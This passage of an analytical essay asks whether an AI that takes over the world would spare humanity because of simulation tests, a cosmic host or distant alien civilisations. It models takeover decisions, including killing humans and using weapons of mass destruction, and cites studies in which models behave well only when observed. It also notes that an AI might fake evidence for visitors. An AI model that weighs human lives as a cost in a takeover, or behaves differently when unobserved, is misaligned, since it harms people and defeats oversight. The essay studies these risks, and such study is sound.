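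| A 1-point lower chance of winning | 1% | 1% | no chance is enough |

The threshold for p − p′ depends only on the ratio of c to r. Matolcsi's offer of ten planets for one requires p − p′ to be above 10%, which is why he wants so many simulations. An AI that values each extra unit of resources less than the last is much easier to persuade. With the square-root utility used earlier, the threshold in the first row falls from about 5 in 100 million to about 2 in a billion, because giving up a tiny share of vast resources matters less to the AI, and a reward of 1% is worth more to it if it would otherwise have nothing.

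Nobody has measured either of the two probabilities whose difference appears in the formula, so the conclusion is not certain, even though these thresholds look very low.

### What would the simulators want?

Soares argued against such schemes in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), parts of which Yudkowsky wrote. He grants that simulations may exist, but asks why their makers would reward an AI for being kind to humans. They might reward it for pursuing its own goals well, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. He thinks people single out kindness because they want things to turn out all right.

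Commenters on *Alignment by default* add that the simulator might be a more powerful AI that is looking for the best way to get rid of humanity and will then carry it out, or a games company choosing an opponent for its players. *Our Reality* suggests that an indifferent AI is simulating our universe to learn what kinds of rival it may meet in space.

Most of these simulators would affect p′ less than they seem to. An AI surveying its rivals can get the information it wants by watching, so it adds nothing to p′ unless it also rewards the simulated AI for killing humans. A simulator that cares about corkscrews also adds nothing, unless sparing the Earth would mean noticeably fewer of them. Matolcsi also says that humanity's descendants have a better reason than most to simulate this moment on Earth. It would be surprising if p and p′ were exactly equal, and p seems somewhat more likely to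 be the larger. But this is a guess about the motives of unknown beings, and if it is wrong, killing humans is the AI's better option under the formula.

Lucius Bushnaq, commenting on Matolcsi's post, pointed out that an AI could also run simulations. After wiping out humanity, it could simulate its own early days many times, so that its younger self would expect to be in one of those simulations rather than one run by humans. Suppose humans win in 1% of worlds and AIs in 99%. If every winner runs a million simulations, the AIs' simulations outnumber the humans' by 99 to 1. The chance that humans are running the test is then about 1%, too low to make it worth giving up one planet in exchange for a promised ten.

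Matolcsi replied that running simulations takes few resources, while providing the rewards takes many. If the AI's simulations offer no reward for killing humans, they lower p but leave p′ at zero, and people could compensate by offering more. To cancel the human offer, the AI would have to match it. It would then be spending many planets to avoid giving up one, which makes sense only if humans win so rarely that they can't offer much.

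### Could the AI see through the test?

Soares imagines someone who trains a young AI in a series of increasingly realistic games, hoping to keep it permanently unsure whether it has reached the real world. He answers that the AI would know, because reality is much richer than anything people could build and some parts of it would be very hard to fake.

This is a good objection to tests that people could run today. Matolcsi's simulators, however, have the resources of many galaxies and only need to fool an AI about as capable as its makers. They could also interfere with its senses or reasoning, though he has doubts about the ethics of this. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* goes further and has the simulators remove evidence of the outside world from mathematics and logic themselves, though it is hard to imagine what that would involve.

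The rule that the AI must commit before it looks matters more than how realistic the simulation is. A real AI that looks first may well discover that its world is real, but if it has already committed, it can't use that discovery. *Alignment by default* argues that a rational AI would anticipate this and refuse to lower its estimate of the chance that it is being tested, whatever it found, because any AI that did lower it would fail the test.

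The AI would have to make its promise when it is clever enough to conquer the world and reliably rewrite its own goals, but not yet clever enough to judge whether its world is real. Matolcsi admits that rewriting goals reliably is close to solving the alignment problem. There may be such a period, but if it lasted only an afternoon, the AI might never make a promise during it.

### Would anyone pay?

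The AI also has to believe that future people will carry out the plan. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, advised Matolcsi not to commit to it now. Shlegeris thought people should commit only to considering the idea carefully once the danger was past, because bargaining with parties they can predict but never contact might have frightening consequences.

Wei Dai, who has written extensively about decision theory, doubted that anybody could commit to it even if they wanted to, because nothing people do today would bind their descendants, or even themselves a million years from now. He compared Matolcsi to a child who vows to spend his future fortune on comic books and action figures, and who will ignore the vow as an adult. Matolcsi answered that a child who promised a hundred-millionth of his fortune would probably keep his word. Dai replied that rich people hardly notice small sums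 because they run out of good things to buy, but people who wanted as many happy lives as possible would always have a use for another planet.

Matolcsi shares some of this worry. He wants to make the promise now because he is afraid for people he loves, and he suspects that after a million safe years he would no longer feel the need. Future people might also object to the tests, since a convincing simulation could contain people who suffer. Matolcsi would prefer to fill it with actors or humans who only seem to be conscious.

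If the AI thinks there is only a one in ten chance that people will go through with the plan, the formula gives a threshold of about 5 in 10 million for the first row of the table, up from about 5 in 100 million, which hardly changes the argument. Doubts would have to be far more severe to defeat it, and a few rich enthusiasts might be enough to pay for the whole scheme.

They would, however, need something to pay with. Soares points out that people cannot reward an AI out of resources that it has given them. If it hands over half the universe and gets 1% back, it ends up with 51%, when it could have kept everything. Matolcsi avoids this by having the payment come from worlds where humans succeeded. What matters is then how common such worlds are. Suppose humans succeed in a share s of worlds and there set aside a share R of everything for rewards. Across all worlds, AIs gain by accepting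 if

s · R > (1 − s) · c.

If c is one part in 100 million, people would need to set aside about 9 parts in 100 million at a success rate of 10%, about 1% of everything they have at one in a million, and nearly all of it at one in 100 million.

In comments that Matolcsi quotes, Soares argued that the true rate could be much lower still. People may be unsure whether humanity will succeed even when the outcome is practically settled, just as they can be unsure of a sum that has only one answer. If success required 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, the survivors could hardly secure a single star for everyone else. Matolcsi replied that the relevant rate is the one for civilizations broadly like ours, including those whose history diverged from ours long ago, and he sees no reason to think it is that small.

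Soares later conceded, after a private discussion with Matolcsi, that an AI unable to tell a convincing simulation from reality should take the offer. He still thought that anyone who traded for our survival, perhaps an alien civilization, might do so on a whim and give us a future that was strange rather than nice.

### Would the AI reason like this at all?

An AI might follow the argument and still ignore it. Few people would give up even a small sum because of a 5 in 100 million chance that they are in a simulation whose makers will repay them. Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed robber who promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over his wallet. An agent that always gave in would soon lose all its money, so a sensible AI might disregard all probabilities below some limit. With a limit of one in a million, it would ignore the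 first row of the table.

Other remote possibilities could also cancel this one out. Commenters on *Alignment by default* mention the chance that surviving humans would fight back successfully or build a second AI. If either chance were one in a million, the AI's expected loss would be 2,000 times what it would give up by leaving us our sunlight. The AI could reduce these dangers by watching people closely, and one commenter notes that they matter less the stronger the AI is. On this view, people would be safer if they were conquered by an overwhelmingly powerful AI than by a weaker one, which is the opposite of what the rest of the debate would suggest.

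Matolcsi doubts that an AI that dismissed simulation arguments out of hand could manage anything as complicated as a takeover. But he also notes that many politically shrewd people would never act on a theory about simulations.

Developers may even have a reason to train AIs to dismiss the possibility that they are in a simulation. Christiano (2015), in *We can imagine two regimes*, considered an AI that kept making bad predictions because it was 99.999% sure it was in a simulation. He regarded this as a failure to learn. He hoped that after the hundredth time the world turned out to be real, the AI would grasp the general principle "I'm not in a simulation". He also rejected the idea that an observer should treat every possible position as equally likely to be its own.

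Yudkowsky replied that the AI might be right to believe it was probably in a simulation. A distant superintelligence that could influence the AI by simulating it might actually run millions of simulations, which would take little of its computing power. In that case, a process that removed only false beliefs would not remove this one.

The exchange concerns a dangerous weakness that Matolcsi's plan relies on. If an AI does what it thinks its simulators want, anyone who might be simulating it can steer it. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* describes a purely predictive AI that gives people bad advice because its most likely simulators would benefit. If developers fixed this weakness, they would also remove the AI's reason to spare us.

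### Two proposals from 2026

Mental Maths Mentor, the pseudonym of a mathematics teacher in Sydney, argues that doubt about whether they are in a simulation will make AIs more cooperative as they become more intelligent. On this account, an AI in a simulation survives if it cooperates and is shut down if it betrays humans. In the real world, cooperation brings stable coexistence and betrayal brings conflict, so cooperation is better in both cases.

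The second half of this comparison is circular, because an AI with a decisive advantage would face no such conflict. The proposal also lacks Matolcsi's rule about binding oneself early, so the AI would behave well only while it remained in doubt.

If AIs plot a rebellion together, any of them might be working for the testers, including the one that suggested it. If each of 20 conspirators had an independent 5% chance of being a plant, the chance of at least one plant would be about 64%. This risk could well discourage AIs that need allies, but it doesn't apply to an AI strong enough to act alone.

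Mental Maths Mentor says the theory fails if deception and power-seeking rise steadily with capability and models give no sign of it. The theory can easily pass this test, because a single well-behaved model would break the pattern. Affonso's results already fit neither the theory nor a steady rise, because two leading models behaved very differently in the last round.

Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, would teach AIs to believe that they live in a simulation. In his "Simulation Theology", a higher intelligence runs our world to train humans, and an AI that harms humans makes the simulation more likely to end. He compares this to research suggesting that people with psychopathic traits commit fewer offenses if they believe in an all-seeing God. He does not claim that the doctrine is true, and he proposes experiments to test whether it reduces deception.

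An AI able to study its own training could discover why it held this belief, and might then drop it. If it kept the belief, it might conclude that it should create adversity for humans, because the simulators Habdank describes want humans to develop resilience under adversity.

### What models do when they suspect a test

Habdank's starting point is better supported than his remedy. He reviews recent studies in which some leading models follow the rules when they think someone is overseeing them and act differently when they think nobody is. He calls this behavior systematic, but the studies show a general tendency in artificial scenarios, which is not enough to establish that.

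These findings partly support the simulation argument, since they suggest that an AI's beliefs about observers can change what it does. But they are discouraging for Matolcsi's plan, which depends on an AI that commits itself before checking whether anyone is watching. A model that behaves well only under observation has learned to check first. The observers in these studies were also ordinary developers who could retrain the model. Nobody has shown that a model would give up something that served its goals because of a one-in-a-million chance of being in a simulation.

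### What humans would get

The argument would give people little protection during a takeover. Matolcsi would reduce the reward for every person the AI killed, but he accepts that it would still use weapons of mass destruction if they made victory more likely. As the last row of the table shows, even a guaranteed reward of 1% would not stop the AI if killing people raised its chance of winning by one percentage point.

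People might get more from an AI that cared only about its own survival. Matolcsi suggests testing such an AI in a simulation and guaranteeing its survival if it hands power to a successor loyal to humans. If it kept power but spared humans, it would have a 50% chance of survival, and if it harmed them, at most 25%. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 40% chance that it is in such a test and expects to survive for certain if it keeps power in the real world. Its overall chance of survival is then 80% if it spares humans and at most 70% if it harms them. Handing over power gives it a better chance than either if the successor is more than two-thirds likely to protect it in the real world. But the AI could also keep power and promise eternal life to every simulated copy of itself, and Matolcsi does not know which offer it would prefer.

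Yudkowsky and Soares think that such possibilities distract from the likely result. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they compare raising them to telling a friend who is about to drink poison that a brilliant doctor might save his life but leave him paralyzed.

If an AI wants as much of the universe as possible, Matolcsi's offer could at most persuade it to leave the Earth to humans. Those who survived the takeover could live there freely, but the AI would decide what technology they could build and would keep everything beyond the planet.

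## Would distant civilisations count as future partners?

An AI that took everything beyond the Earth might eventually meet another civilisation doing the same. Even if the AI had defeated all its rivals on Earth, it would then have a peer again, and that peer might care what had happened to the AI's makers. Unlike the simulators in Matolcsi's plan, this civilisation would be in the AI's own universe and could meet it where their territories bordered.

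### Bostrom's cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that humanity probably lives within a "cosmic host", an entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. Its members could be civilizations spanning whole galaxies, superintelligent AIs, the makers of a simulation, or gods. He thinks a host is likely because it could exist in several ways: we may live in a simulation, the universe may be infinite or so large that it almost certainly contains advanced civilizations, or there may be many universes or a god. Humans may also build a superintelligence that later becomes part of the host.

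The host might care about regions it does not control. It could influence an AI there by making its own conduct in places the AI cares about depend on how it expects the AI to act. The AI might also come within the host's reach later. Bostrom gives moral reasons to respect the host's norms too, but an AI indifferent to morality would respond only to the prudential reason that its own prospects may depend on whether it complied.

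However, much of the case for a host rests on civilizations that would not be future partners. An infinite universe would contain infinitely many civilizations, but almost all of them would be too far away ever to reach us, and other universes may be just as inaccessible. Bostrom says it is far from certain, and arguably not even likely, that the observable universe contains anyone else. An AI could therefore be almost sure that a host exists and still doubt that it will ever meet a member.

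### When expanding civilizations might meet

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, are more optimistic about a meeting. They assume that life must pass several very unlikely "hard steps" to become as advanced as us. The chance of passing all n steps by time t rises as tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce advanced life. Some stars last roughly two thousand times as long as the Sun, so most advanced life should appear long after us. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by proposing that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, leaving no empty space for new ones to arise in.

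In their model, these "grabby" civilizations all spread at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control and last until another one displaces them. Earth's history gives a rough value for n, and the date of our arrival suggests how often such civilizations appear. We see none in the sky, which suggests that they spread at more than half the speed of light, because we would probably have seen slower ones coming.

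The model implies that expanding civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that our descendants could meet them in about 200 million to 2 billion years. With n at 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of simulated civilisations meet another between 0.5 and 2.2 billion years after they appear, and 1% do so within 19 million years. With n at 12 and expansion at three-quarters of the speed of light, the middle half meet another after 0.2 to 0.9 billion years, and 1% do so within 6 million years.

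These numbers are precise for estimates drawn from one known civilization, and they depend on the assumption that we would have noticed any others. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might expand without leaving signs we could see from here, so an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence than Hanson and colleagues suppose. An AI could then still meet another civilization, but it would be harder to predict when.

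If the model is roughly right, an AI that conquers the Earth will not have conquered everyone for good. But a meeting with a distant civilisation is so far off that it matters only to an AI that cares about the very distant future.

### How far a response can travel

Under the standard model of cosmology, the universe expands faster and faster, which carries most galaxies out of each other's reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that nothing leaving the Earth today can reach a galaxy now more than about 16.5 billion light-years away. Fewer than 5% of the galaxies we can observe are close enough. The same limit applies to what can reach us. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it, so we will never see them as they are today.

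Punishment requires news to travel out and a response to travel back. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the limit, which he puts at 16.6 billion light-years, as a budget that every journey uses up. He wrote about the colonies of a single civilization, but the arithmetic also works for two. If observers are R billion light-years away and send a fleet at a fraction v of the speed of light, they can respond only if

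R + R/v ≤ 16.6.

A civilization up to 8.3 billion light-years away could learn of a betrayal today and send a reply here at the speed of light. A fleet at half that speed could come from up to about 5.5 billion light-years away. A response could therefore reach here from at most an eighth of the volume that the AI could ever affect. A civilization farther out could still meet the AI's colonies if both were already expanding.

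Olson also counts how many successive messages two places can exchange before they lose contact. The table adds how patient an AI must be for such exchanges to support cooperation in the textbook game, where δ must be at least one half per exchange.

| Distance | Messages possible | Time for a message and reply | Cooperation fails if the AI discounts each year by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million light-years (a galaxy just outside our own group) | about 2,770 | 12 million years | 6 in 100 million |
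| 11 million light-years | about 1,510 | 22 million years | 3 in 100 million |
| 230 million light-years | about 70 | 460 million years | 1.5 in a billion |
| 1 billion light-years | about 16 | over 2 billion years | 3 in 10 billion |
| More than 16.6 billion light-years | none | never | no patience is enough |

An AI that valued next year one part in a million less than this year would be extremely patient by human standards, but it would still give almost no weight to a reply from any of these places.

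The number of messages is also limited, so backward induction could undermine cooperation. Seventy messages make 35 exchanges. By the formula of Kreps and colleagues, a game that short guarantees cooperation at the start only if one side believes there is more than about an 18% chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat.

However, nobody knows the limit exactly, which weakens the induction. The standard cosmological model may even be wrong about the acceleration. *ΛCDM* (2025) reports evidence that the dark energy driving the acceleration changes over time. The evidence comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which has measured the distances of more than 20 million galaxies. It reaches 3 to 4 sigma, which means that chance alone would produce a deviation this large between once in about 370 tries (3 sigma) and once in about 16,000 (4 sigma). Li, Du and colleagues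 (2026), in *Dark Energy in the DESI Era*, warn that physicists still have to separate new physics from systematic errors in the data. *Does DESI point towards transient cosmic acceleration?* (2026) explores a model in which the acceleration could be temporary. If it is, regions that now look permanently out of reach might not be, and an AI could be less sure that nobody would ever arrive.

If the standard model is right, there will eventually be a final round with outsiders. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years no group of galaxies will be able to affect any other. An AI that controlled our group of 55 galaxies could then be certain that no outsiders would arrive. If it had spared humans only to impress outsiders, it would no longer have a reason to spare them.

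### What would have to go right

For another civilization to restrain the AI now, it would have to exist, meet the AI, learn what happened to humans, care about it and be able to respond. Suppose the AI puts the chances of these at 50%, 50%, 20%, 2% and 50%, respectively, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold. The chance of all five is then 1 in 2,000. If the response would take away 1% of everything the AI has, the AI's expected loss from killing humans is five millionths of what it has.

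The expected loss in the example may be enough to give the AI a reason to keep people alive. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of its eventual resources. The expected loss is at least 5,000 times that. If the meeting is a billion years away and the AI discounts each year by one part in a billion, the loss shrinks by about two-thirds but is still larger than what the AI would give up to keep people alive. At one part in 100 million, the loss shrinks by a factor of 22,000 and is smaller than what the AI would give up.

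The 2% chance that the others care is the least certain of these numbers. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) argues that an AI might one day meet an alien AI that stayed loyal to its own makers and would punish one that didn't. It concedes that humans might matter as little in such a meeting as honey bees have mattered in human diplomacy. The alien AIs might also have killed their own makers. Bostrom notes that if failed attempts to control AIs generally produce AIs with the same goal, a host made up of such AIs might even prefer that humans fail to control theirs.

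Expecting to meet another civilisation could also give an AI a reason to kill humans. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* points out that humans might side with a rival civilisation when it arrived. The AI therefore has to subtract the expected losses of keeping humans alive from the expected benefits, just as it had to allow for simulators who might reward the opposite of kindness.

Distant civilisations would also need reliable information about how the AI had behaved. Television signals that have already left the Earth are beyond the AI's control, though Ord says they may become too faint to detect. Visitors who arrived in a billion years would mostly depend on evidence that the AI had kept. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect them to inspect the AI's mind instead. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* answers that neither side could safely open its mind to a stranger of unknown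 strength, whereas anyone can see that humans are still alive. But sparing humans takes so few resources that an AI planning to betray the visitors could do it too.

### Neighbors and conquerors

Meeting a distant civilisation could begin a very long repeated game if the two sides have colonies near each other. Colonies in neighbouring star systems could exchange messages every few years, and colonies in the same galaxy would never lose contact through cosmic expansion. Contact between home planets a billion light-years apart seems close to a one-off event, because they could hardly bargain and a promise might be out of date before it arrived. The players in the repeated game would be distant descendants or copies of the original AI, and the other civilisation would have to hold them responsible for what the original AI did.

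The newcomers might also be much stronger. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, found that seeing almost any other expanding civilization means one's own expansion will be limited. Hanson and colleagues make no assumption about whether civilizations fight when they meet or keep peaceful borders. If the stronger side would take everything no matter how the AI had treated humans, as a last generation of AIs might, the AI gains nothing from having spared them.

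A strong civilization could also impose rules on the AI that the civilization itself doesn't follow. The AI would have good reason to obey once the two had met, but to obey beforehand it would have to guess the rules. Bostrom expects good members of the host to be cooperative and respectful of others, but he doesn't know what the host's norms are. They might protect living humans or concern something that has never occurred to us.

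### Would a record of humanity be enough?

Even if the AI wanted something to show visitors, it might not need eight billion living people. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving only digital copies of human minds might use about a trillionth of the AI's resources, compared with up to a billionth for preserving the Earth. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* argues that killing humans is irreversible, so an uncertain AI should keep its options open. But detailed scans would keep many of those options open with far fewer resources.

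Visitors would want different evidence depending on why they care. Historians might accept an archive. Visitors deciding whether to trust the AI would want to know whether it had kept its promises, and an archive of people it had killed would suggest it had not. Visitors who cared about human welfare would want people to be living well, which is hard to check. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* admits that the AI might find it easier to fake the evidence, and that visitors who expected this might not bother to ask for any.

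*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists payment from aliens among several reasons why an AI might keep humans alive. It gives a rough guess that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. Soares, writing as So8res, replies that AIs selling backups of humans to aliens is a narrow and unlikely outcome, and that most versions of it would involve what people ordinarily call death. The prospect of first waking up in an alien zoo billions of years from now would not comfort people today.

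### Cooperation without any contact

Some people argue that an AI should cooperate even with civilisations it can never meet, because its own choice is evidence about what similar minds elsewhere will choose. Unlike arguments based on future partners, this one, called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), does not depend on anyone responding later.

Suppose two AIs that reason alike play a single round of the textbook prisoner's dilemma, and p is the chance that they make the same choice. An AI that cooperates can expect 3p, and one that betrays can expect p + 5(1 − p), so cooperation looks better if p is above 5/7, or about 71%. This calculation doesn't involve δ, so the other AI could be far beyond the limit that Ord describes. An AI that counts only what its choice causes would reject the argument and betray, because its choice cannot change what the other does.

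If the argument works, an AI could face a true final round and cooperate anyway, but that would not necessarily help humans. The AI's partners would be minds like itself, and it would want their help with its own goals. Sparing humans would benefit it only if that choice was correlated with distant AIs doing things it valued. An AI that is indifferent to humans has no reason to care how other AIs treat their makers.

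### How language models respond to the idea

*ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a 2026 post, tested whether written principles could make current models defer to a cosmic host. Its author started with 37 clauses modeled on an early set of principles that Anthropic used for Claude. Six AI delegates, each with a different ethical outlook, proposed changes to every clause. The outlooks, listed on the project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, include Kantian ethics, consequentialist ethics and one that represents the host. A model then combined the changes into two documents, one putting the chance that the host exists at 10% and the other at 90%.

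Models read these documents along with 30 stories based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each story, a model had to choose between putting human welfare first, reducing suffering and following the host's norms. Without any document, Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's norms 18% of the time, compared with 3–7% for two versions of Claude Opus and 0–11% for two versions of GPT-5. With the 90% document, Gemini's share rose to 35%, Claude Opus 4.6's changed by only 3 points, and GPT-5.1 chose the host's norms less often than it had without a document.

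Another document omitted aliens and simulations, keeping only the reasoning about which policies similar agents should all adopt. It moved Gemini even more, by 25 points. This suggests that Gemini responded more to the argument for cooperating without contact than to the prospect of meeting anyone. But the document also dropped a rule that put preventing severe suffering first, which could explain part of the difference. Most results come from three runs, and the author is unsure whether the models were reasoning or matching patterns.

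The stories gave the models nothing to lose, so they provide little evidence about whether fear of strangers would restrain an AI that had power. They also set the host's wishes against human welfare, which is a useful warning because an AI that took distant civilisations seriously might decide that they wanted something other than our survival.
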